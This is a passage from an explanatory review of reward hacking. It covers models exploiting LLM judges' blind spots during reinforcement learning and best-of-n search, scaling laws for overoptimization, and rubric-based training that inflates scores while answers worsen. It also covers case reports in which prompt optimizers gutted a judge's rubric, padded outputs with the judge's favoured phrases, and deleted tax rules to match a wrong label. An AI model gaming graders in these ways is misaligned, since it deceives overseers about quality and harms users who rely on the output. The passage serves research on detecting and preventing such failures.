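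### Predictions recorded in advance

Lyu and colleagues ran ten more experiments in which they committed to a prediction before training. In six, they planted only two kinds of empty answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one kind and either frequency or the false-positive rate pointed to the other. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

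| Judge | Kind of empty answer | Frequency | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| | Explanation without working | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| | Opening phrase only | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Explanation without working | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
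| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

Exposure correctly predicted which kind of mistake would be found first in all six runs. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in the four runs with the first two pairs, and predictions based on frequency alone would have been wrong in the two runs with the third pair.

They also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure, which gives step 84 for an exposure of 3.3. In all six runs, exploitation began within the 90% prediction window but early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The formula therefore seems to get the order of magnitude right but overestimate the time before exploitation begins.

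The other four experiments repeated earlier runs with one kind of empty answer masked, meaning that a rule rejected it whatever the judge's verdict. In two of them, Lyu and colleagues masked the kind with the highest false-positive rate. The model had exploited a different kind first in the earlier runs, and it did so again. In the other two, they masked the kind that the model had exploited first. The model exploited another kind instead, so masking delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

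Exposure predicted the outcome of three of the four masked runs, and the false-positive rate alone predicted none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted 30% of responses of the predicted kind, barely more than the 26% it accepted overall. GRPO rewards a response only for scoring better than other responses to the same problem, so responses of this kind gained almost nothing from being accepted.

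### How many undeserved rewards it takes

The kind of empty answer that took over had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation set in. If it always takes about 500 rewards, we can use a flaw's starting frequency to estimate how long it will take before the model exploits it. Suppose the model writes 256 responses per step and the judge accepts 60% of the bad ones.

| Share of responses | Undeserved rewards per step | Steps to reach 500 | Queries to the judge |
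|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1 | About 160 | 42,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.015 | Over 32,000 | 8.3 million |

In a 300-step run, the rarer flaw would be rewarded about five times. Its frequency, 0.01%, is close to the model's combined rate for all 14 kinds before any were planted. Such rarity probably explains why the model did not learn to exploit the judges' blind spots in the control runs, even though those runs used the judge that accepted empty answers most readily.

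The calculation assumes that the flaw's frequency stays fixed, but every reward makes the flaw a little more common, so later rewards come faster. In the main runs, the first kind of flaw to be exploited was rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times its starting exposure. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs therefore gives about 90 steps for the 2% flaw instead of 160. A flaw can also become less common. Planted answers became rarer during training unless the judge accepted them, so a rare flaw might disappear before it was rewarded often enough to spread.

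Best-of-n selection can exploit a judge's flaw after far fewer acceptances than training needs. If the judge scores a bad output above every other candidate, best-of-n will choose it once it appears and passes. On average, that takes 1/(0.0001 × 0.6), or about 17,000 draws, for the rarer flaw and 83 draws for the more common one. So a single large best-of-n search could return an output that exploits a flaw, even if the exploit would take millions of queries to spread through training.

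### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts only which kind of empty answer a model exploits first. In six runs, the model later began to exploit a second kind, and in all six the judge accepted that kind more often than the first. In three of the runs with two planted kinds, the second followed the first by 10, 20 and 130 steps and had replaced it by the end of training.

This happens because GRPO makes a kind of answer more common when the judge accepts it more often than the average answer to the same problem. At the start of the run with Qwen2.5-7B, the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses, so the lone symbol, accepted 69% of the time, was far above average. Once most responses were the lone symbol, the average was also close to 69%, and the opening phrase, accepted 86% of the time, had the advantage.

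The second kind can take over only if the model is still producing it by then. In one run, the model stopped producing the kind with the higher false-positive rate before that rate could give it an advantage, and the first kind stayed dominant. A judge's worst blind spot may therefore have no effect early in training and become the main problem later, or it may never matter.

### Beyond planted answers

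Lyu and colleagues worked with one small model, on maths problems with whole-number answers, for 300 steps. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the model, so they are not fully independent tests. A larger model may find blind spots outside the 14 kinds, and exposure can't be used to rank a kind of output that no one has thought to look for.

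A flaw could become frequent enough without anyone planting it if it came from another model, since developers often fine-tune on text that an existing model wrote. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a number puzzle in which a model can earn the reward without solving the problem. Fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples strongly affected later reinforcement learning, although only 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, exploited the reward. That share is close to the middle dose in the planting experiment.

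A flaw may also spread because it happens to accompany good work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases by adding a fixed bonus whenever a response had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They did not plant the features in the model's training data. The model began exploiting the bonus as early as step 68 for one bias and as late as step 478 for another.

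The bonus was the same size for every feature, so most of the difference in timing probably came from the model. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of finding each feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. On medical questions, the odds of a warm, blessing tone were about the same in both (a ratio of 1.02), and exploitation began at step 68. The odds of self-praise were 0.57 times as high in successful responses, and exploitation began at step 460. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model exploited three biases, again in order from the highest ratio to the lowest. Their explanation is that training on good answers also reinforces whatever tends to come with them.

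In two of Wang and colleagues' eight settings, the model never exploited the bonus. They think this is because the features were rare in those tasks, which fits the exposure account. The evidence is thin, with one run per setting and a four-billion-parameter model, but it comes from open-ended writing rather than maths.

### Why hard problems are riskier

In the planting experiment, the model exploited the judge only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the original model solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. They ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set. In seven pairs, the model exploited the judge on the hard set but not the easy one. On easy problems, even kinds of empty answer with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread.

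The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, since they accepted 14.7% of empty answers on both sets. What changed was the value of each acceptance. GRPO takes the reward for an answer, subtracts the average for its group of eight, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

Training reinforces an answer more strongly when its advantage is larger. An accepted answer has an advantage of 2.5 if the judge accepts only that one out of eight, and 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. On a hard problem, an empty answer may well be the only one that passes. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so the advantage of an accepted empty answer was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

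Easy problems can even discourage an exploit. A kind that passes 40% of the time is well above the average on the hard set but below it on the easy set, so training would make it more common in one case and rarer in the other. Lyu and colleagues took this into account with a second score, in which q₀ is the share of the starting model's responses that the judge accepts:

p × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀)).

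It raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because it gave low scores to the frequent but harmless kinds on easy problems.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. Lyu and colleagues calculate that even in those versions, an accepted empty answer would be worth about twice as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The comparison is weakened because the hard and easy sets came partly from different collections of problems. Lyu and colleagues still found the gap in acceptance rates when they looked at a single collection, but they didn't train on one alone.

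Difficulty also seems to make models attempt exploits more often. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play *Wordle*, the *Tower of Hanoi* and a sliding-tile puzzle, in versions that contained a hidden solution and a bug that a player could exploit. Each model played ten rounds of each game at each of five difficulty levels. The rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. A hard task can therefore make models attempt an exploit more often and increase the reward for it.

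### The same filter on easy and hard tasks

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and a program keeps whatever the judge accepts. Even without any training, a larger share of the kept answers will be wrong on hard tasks, because the model producing them is right less often.

| Attempts that are right | Right answers kept, per 100,000 attempts | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
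|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row. As the tasks get harder, the number of wrong answers it keeps hardly changes, but right answers become so scarce that the wrong ones far outnumber them. For 84% of the kept answers to be right on the hardest tasks, the judge could accept only about one wrong answer in 5,500.

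More attempts don't solve the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a program that draws N answers and submits a random one of those that the judge accepts. If a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, the program succeeds with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. The success rate therefore can't rise above the first factor, however many attempts are made. In the hardest row of the table, that limit is 4.5%, and 100 attempts give a success rate of 4.0%.

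We often don't know how hard a task is, but a long series of rejections suggests that it is hard. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a mixture of easy and hard tasks that all go through the same imperfect checker. Suppose half the tasks are like the first row of the table and half are like the last. If the judge accepts the first attempt, the answer is right 72% of the time. If the first attempt it accepts is the 21st, that falls to 39%, because most of the easy tasks would have produced an accepted answer by then. If it is the 51st, the figure is 7.5%.

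*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for a model's solutions to maths problems. In its measurements too, the more attempts a problem needed before the checker accepted an answer, the more often that answer was wrong. LLM judges underestimated how often the checker accepted wrong answers.

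## When does a higher score mean a worse result?

More attempts don't hurt a program that submits any answer its checker accepts, because its success rate rises towards a limit and doesn't fall. They can hurt a program that keeps the highest-scoring output, because the outputs at the very top of a grader's ranking may be worse than the ones just below them, and a longer search is more likely to reach the top. Whether the top outputs are worse depends on how the grader's errors change as the score rises.

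### Curves that rise and then fall

The first careful measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate the outputs at every stage of a long search would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters took their place, and its scores counted as true quality. The experiments had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to instructions, and the gold model picked the better one in each pair. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
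2. A smaller reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the gold model's choices.
3. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning searched for responses that the smaller model scored highly.
4. The gold model scored what the search had found.

The average gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score roughly follows one of two formulas:

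best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast quality improves early, and β sets how fast the grader's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the search method and the reward model. Quality peaks where the slope of each formula is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
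| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that of the peak | About 7.4 times that of the peak |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. Quality then peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. At 60,000 draws the gain is still 1.16, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion draws. Quality falls slowly after the peak because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run that peaks at step 1,000 could lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

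The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and the formula predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse overall.

Both curves are averages over many prompts. Scores on a single prompt are much more erratic, so one prompt isn't enough to locate the peak. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

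Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could take more optimization before quality fell. The size of the model writing the responses mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, partly because its score started higher, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. That comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

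The gold model is also a learned grader. If it shares a flaw with the smaller reward models, exploiting that flaw raises measured quality in these experiments, and people might notice a decline before the gold score drops.

### How much search the training data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more search, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found no clean formula for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model of the problem. It has four quantities:

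- σ is the standard deviation of true quality among all possible responses, which they assume follows a normal distribution.
- M is the number of comparisons in the training data.
- p is the chance that any given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt.
- K is the limit on KL divergence from the starting model, in nats.

The average gain in true quality is then at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

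The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the search is too weak to use everything in the data. If the logarithm is smaller, the search can already use everything in the data, so a stronger search can't raise the limit.

The proof handles the two terms separately. For the first, the starting model chooses responses without knowing their quality, so the quality of its choice has standard deviation σ. A standard inequality from information theory then says that a move of K nats can raise the average by at most

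K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive number t. The choice of t that makes this smallest is √(2K)/σ, and it gives σ·√(2K).

The second term depends on the M comparisons, which involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so the best guess for those is average quality. About 2pM of the responses in the data suit the prompt, and no method can do better than choose the best of them, or an average response if they are all below average. Bounding the expected maximum gives the same expression as before with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, which is σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). This bound holds however the reward model is trained.

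If we assume p is 0.001, then 300,000 comparisons include about 600 responses that suit a typical prompt. The logarithmic term is then log 601, or 6.4 nats, which is roughly the divergence of best-of-1,600 sampling. The gain can't exceed 3.6 standard deviations, no matter how long the search runs.

| Comparisons (p = 0.001) | Divergence the data can support | Equivalent best-of-n | Largest possible gain |
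|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4.1 nats | About 170 | 2.9σ |
| 300,000 | 6.4 nats | About 1,600 | 3.6σ |
| 3,000,000 | 8.7 nats | About 16,000 | 4.2σ |

Ten times as much data supports about ten times as many draws, but each tenfold increase improves the result less. The number of draws the data can support depends just as strongly on p. If p were 0.01, 300,000 comparisons could support about 16,000 draws. Aouad and colleagues don't estimate p, so the formula can't yet give a safe number of draws for a particular reward model.

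Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of the limit. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking of those responses if the labels are exact and most of it if they are noisy. It requires p·√(2M) to be at least 4, which takes 8 million comparisons when p is 0.001. The example has only 300,000, so its data might support less than the 6.4-nat limit.

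The model also treats each response's quality as independent of the others. A real reward model that learns from one good explanation of photosynthesis will probably score another good one highly, and p has to represent all generalization of this kind.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They ran best-of-n with each trained model, using up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They checked which function of M best fitted these peaks. The table gives R², the share of variation each function explains, for three settings. With noisy labels, about a third of the comparisons named the wrong response as better.

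| Reward model | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, √(log M) had an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.972 for the largest. Replacing best-of-n with a gentler form of selection that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave almost the same results.

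This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence that they follow √(log M) specifically. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is almost linear in log M, so log M would fit about as well. Each fit also used only ten reward models and left the starting level and slope as free parameters, which the theory would fix if anyone knew σ and p.

### From a plateau to a decline

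The formula of Aouad and colleagues predicts a plateau. Once the data run out, more search can't raise the limit on quality, but nothing in the formula lowers it either. Ordinary noise doesn't produce a decline either. Suppose the grader's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Among outputs with score s, the average true quality is then

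s × (variance of quality)/(variance of quality + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score reflects, on average, half a point of quality and half a point of error. Higher scores therefore overstate quality by more, but the output with the highest score still has the highest expected quality.

True quality is the score minus the error, so quality falls only if the average error grows by more than one point for each point the score rises. This had happened by the third round of the invented essay judge, which scored the 1,300-word essay six points higher than the 600-word one. The longer essay's error was 14 points larger, so its true quality was eight points lower.

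### When rare errors are enormous

Errors can grow faster than the score if a few of them are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. An error is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the chance that the error exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Huge errors are still rare, but they are common enough to dominate the top of the ranking.

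A limit on KL divergence gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. A model could raise the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000. This would add about 15 points to its average score with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The model would write the same as before in nearly every case, so its true quality would hardly change. If the errors were light-tailed, with a chance of e^(−x), gaining 15 points from them would require at least 12 nats.

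Kwa and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any heavy-tailed score, any target average and any positive limit on divergence. They also study a search that accepts only outputs scoring above a cutoff. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, raising the cutoff eventually brings the average quality of accepted outputs back to its starting level, because an extreme score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. If errors are independent and have light enough tails, average quality keeps rising with the cutoff, provided that quality has no upper limit.

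A judge that scores out of 100 can be wrong by at most 100 points, but many reward models have no fixed maximum. Kwa and colleagues tested two of them, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 responses from an ordinary chat model roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random words fit that pattern less clearly. An automated search with access to the reward model's weights found text with unusually high scores, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. Making the chat model use the best example in 1% of its responses would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

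Both reward models were small by today's standards, and a stronger search might have found larger errors. But if most reward models have light tails, enormous errors don't explain why quality fell in the earlier experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in those experiments depended on quality, so the features that earned undeserved points also made responses worse.

They give an example in which light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality can still make higher-scoring outputs worse. True quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The grader scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but for outputs within one standard deviation of the average, it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. By our calculation, outputs scoring above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those scoring above 3 average only 0.34. About 97%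 of the outputs scoring above 3 are middling ones with large positive errors, because outputs whose true quality is above 3 are so rare. An essay judge could behave like this if it scored outstanding and terrible essays reliably but was erratic about the ones in between.

### Four possible shapes

For best-of-n, the average quality at each point in the grader's ranking determines the whole curve. Let r(u) be the average true quality at rank u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. Since the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the formula for KL divergence, its average true quality is

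the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from u = 0 to u = 1.

As n grows, more of the weight goes to ranks close to 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to sort the possible outcomes into four shapes. The sorting holds if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking.

| True quality from the bottom of the ranking to the top | Result of drawing more outputs | Name |
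|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Keeps improving | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Improves, then gets worse | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Gets worse, then improves | Reward grokking |
| Falls throughout | Gets worse from the start | Immediate decline |

In the second and third rows, the first stage may be missing if quality changes direction at a low point in the ranking, because even two draws favour its upper half. If quality rises and falls several times along the ranking, the curve may change direction more than once.

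The third shape could occur with a judge that usually gives padded essays higher scores but gives its highest scores only to long essays that are also thorough. Someone who tried best-of-5 and saw quality fall would reject this judge, although best-of-5,000 might work well. The opposite mistake, accepting a judge that fails under heavier search, is probably more common, because a short trial of a judge with the second shape shows only the improvement.

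Even a small flaw can cause a decline. Suppose that r(u) = 100u − 60u⁹⁹. Quality then rises to about 95 over the first 96% of the ranking and drops to 40 at the top. The winner's average quality is 100n/(n + 1) − 60n/(n + 99).

| Draws (n) | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 5 | 80 |
| 14 | 86 |
| 50 | 78 |
| 100 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 45 |

Quality peaks at 14 draws, and at 1,000 draws the result is slightly worse than with no search. A random sample of 20 outputs would include, on average, fewer than one from the part of the ranking where this grader goes wrong. Finding the peak in advance therefore requires measuring true quality among the highest-scoring outputs.

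Khalaf and colleagues produced this pattern on purpose with 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They took a grader that ranked the responses perfectly and changed it so that, among the top few percent of scores, a higher score meant a worse response. As n grew, the quality of the best-of-n response rose and then fell, and the fall began at a smaller n when the reversed part was larger. They also trained small reward models on the choices of a larger one, without planting any flaw, and quality again rose and then fell in some runs.

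### Training against a rubric

A judge that works from a rubric makes many small decisions in place of one overall judgment, so no single error can produce a huge reward. But a model can still collect many small undeserved rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met.

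The experiments used two judges in separate runs. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of each. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and took no part in the training.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

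| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited criteria were undeserved. The true share may be higher, because a criterion counted as undeserved only if every panel member agreed. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave better answers, but their share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about as much. One plausible reason is that the model makes the easy improvements first, which leaves the judge's errors as the main remaining source of reward.

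The panel's scores for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. There was a similar reversal on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Training against the weak judge still left the model better than it started on both measures, but the second half of the run brought no benefit or did slight harm. Each setting had only one training run, so these small differences could be partly due to chance.

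### Three ways a judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. A language model described what had gone wrong in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of failure | Share of cases | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
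| Credit for part of a requirement | 36.0% | Names the side effect and says how to treat it | An answer that only names the side effect |
| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | Says that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy | General advice to ask a doctor before taking it |
| Credit for a loose match | 29.4% | Explains why the test can miss early infections | A general paragraph about the test's accuracy |

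The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. A stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. This is useful when designing tests for a judge, although language models sorted the errors and may have similar blind spots.

All three types reward answers that discuss topics close to the point without making it. A model can learn to write such answers by briefly covering many related topics, which takes no unusual wording and looks much like thoroughness.

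### When the rubric itself misleads

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the medical model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

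The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a particular style. Less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoids" criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

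Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the "contains" criteria tended to include more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. The model may have made more mistakes because it wrote longer answers with more claims, rather than because it became more careless, and the rubric had little penalty for the extra mistakes. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric to test this explanation.

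The severity of the decline depends partly on whether the panel's ratings without the rubric measure quality fairly. The panel had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model's style, and no human readers made the same comparison. A doctor preparing a case might prefer the longer answer. The loss of more than 0.8 points on factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

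This makes the HealthBench result less reassuring. The model trained with the strong judge improved on HealthBench, but about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards content for being present. When the panel rated the answers to HealthBench questions without any rubric, the overall score fell from 4.64 to 4.41. If two rubrics have the same gap, scores on both can rise while the answers get worse.

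A stronger judge limited the damage. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

### Adding one known flaw

We can't tell how much damage each flaw caused in these runs, because the judges and rubrics had many. Wang and colleagues planted single biases, which makes the damage easier to trace. Responses with the rewarded feature, such as self-praise, got a 0.5-point bonus, so they could beat responses that the ordinary judge scored almost half a point higher. The model could therefore raise its score by adding the feature, even at some loss of quality.

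In the six settings where the model exploited the bonus, the score with the bonus kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. The trained models were then tested on separate benchmarks, including HealthBench and IFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

| | IFBench, after training on instruction-following | HealthBench, after training on medical questions |
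|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a particular format | 27.3 | |
| Bonus for a warm, blessing tone | | 43.2 |

All six models trained with a bonus did worse than those trained without one, and four did worse than the original model before any training. The runs in each column differed only in the bonus, so the bonus is the likely cause, although each setting was run only once.

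How quickly a model exploited a flaw after discovering it seemed to depend on how easily it could write the rewarded feature. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features. In the five runs that rewarded these easier features, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the start of exploitation. The format spread much more slowly, and raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made little difference.

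The damage didn't show up on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares two answers to a general question, the model that had learned during instruction-following training to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the original model and 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features as the bonus.

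## What happened when prompt and program searches ran against automatic graders?

The models that learned to praise themselves for a bonus did so through weight changes, but searches over prompts and programs can exploit a grader without changing any weights.

By 2024, Pan and colleagues had described in-context reward hacking, in which a language model exploits a measure by responding to feedback in its prompt, without any training. They looked for harmful side effects, such as a post becoming more abusive as a model keeps rewriting it to attract more readers.

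*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used a narrower test, which needs only a score and the quality it is meant to measure. One language model wrote an essay under one prompt, scored and commented on it under another, and then revised it using the comments. Human annotators later scored the essays by the same criteria, and the paper counted a significant gap between their scores and the model's as reward hacking. Such gaps appeared even though nobody had told the model to exploit the scoring. Using one model for both jobs probably made them more likely, since the writer and the evaluator would share blind spots.

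### A judge that lost its rubric

Companies now run loops of this kind on the prompts behind their products. Wahi's September 2026 field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several of them, covering ten evaluation suites (sets of test cases with reference answers) and about fifty rounds of search. Nine suites cover contracts and other legal documents, and one covers software. In a typical round, a language model studies the failed cases and rewrites the prompt, and the program keeps the new version if the pass rate doesn't fall.

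In an early prototype of the search that tuned a code-quality judge, the judge rated code from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The average gap between its ratings and the reference ratings started at 0.96 points, and the search tried to reduce it.

1. The optimizer replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder.
2. The judge, with no rubric to follow, wrote ordinary prose and left out the ratings.
3. The program that reads the judge's replies found no ratings, so it filled in a 3 for every quality and reported no error.
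4. The average error fell to 0.92, and the search kept the gutted prompt as its new best.

A constant rating can have a lower average error than a useful judge. Suppose engineers rate four pieces of code 2, 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the code perfectly, but its average error is 1. Rating everything 3 has an average error of 0.75, although it doesn't distinguish the best code from the worst. A search that scored judges on how well they ranked the code would have rejected the constant-rating placeholder.

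Wahi is inconsistent about how this was discovered. In the text, Wahi credits a human audit alone, but the same incident appears in the table of candidates that automatic checks rejected.

### The judge's favourite words

On most of the legal suites, the system had to decide whether a clause broke a rule, quote the offending words and explain the problem. A judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge was quite sensitive to wording, and in one case it failed a correct explanation that lacked a standard phrase.

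The optimizer exploited this preference by changing the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. This raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving precision.

Wahi attributes the whole gain to wording. The precision figure supports that only indirectly, because it measures which clauses the system flagged, not how well it explained them. The original 23.1% may also have been too low, if the judge had been failing sound explanations for their wording.

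The two percentages probably also come from different numbers of cases. The suites with this kind of judge appear to have had fewer than 20 cases each, and at that size 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% requires 5, 10 or 15 cases. Still, repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, so a jump this large is unlikely to be chance.

### A wrong label and a missing tax rule

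In another search, the judge did its job and the reference answer was wrong.

1. Human reviewers had recorded their decisions on each clause, along with comments. The program that turned these records into labels looked for a particular piece of text and, if it was missing, labelled the clause acceptable whatever the comment said.
2. An agreement that lacked required tax clauses therefore got the label "acceptable".
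3. The system under test correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm.
4. The optimizer treated the false alarm as a failure to fix, and deleted the tax rules from the prompt.
5. The system stopped reporting missing tax clauses, so it agreed with the label and its score went up.

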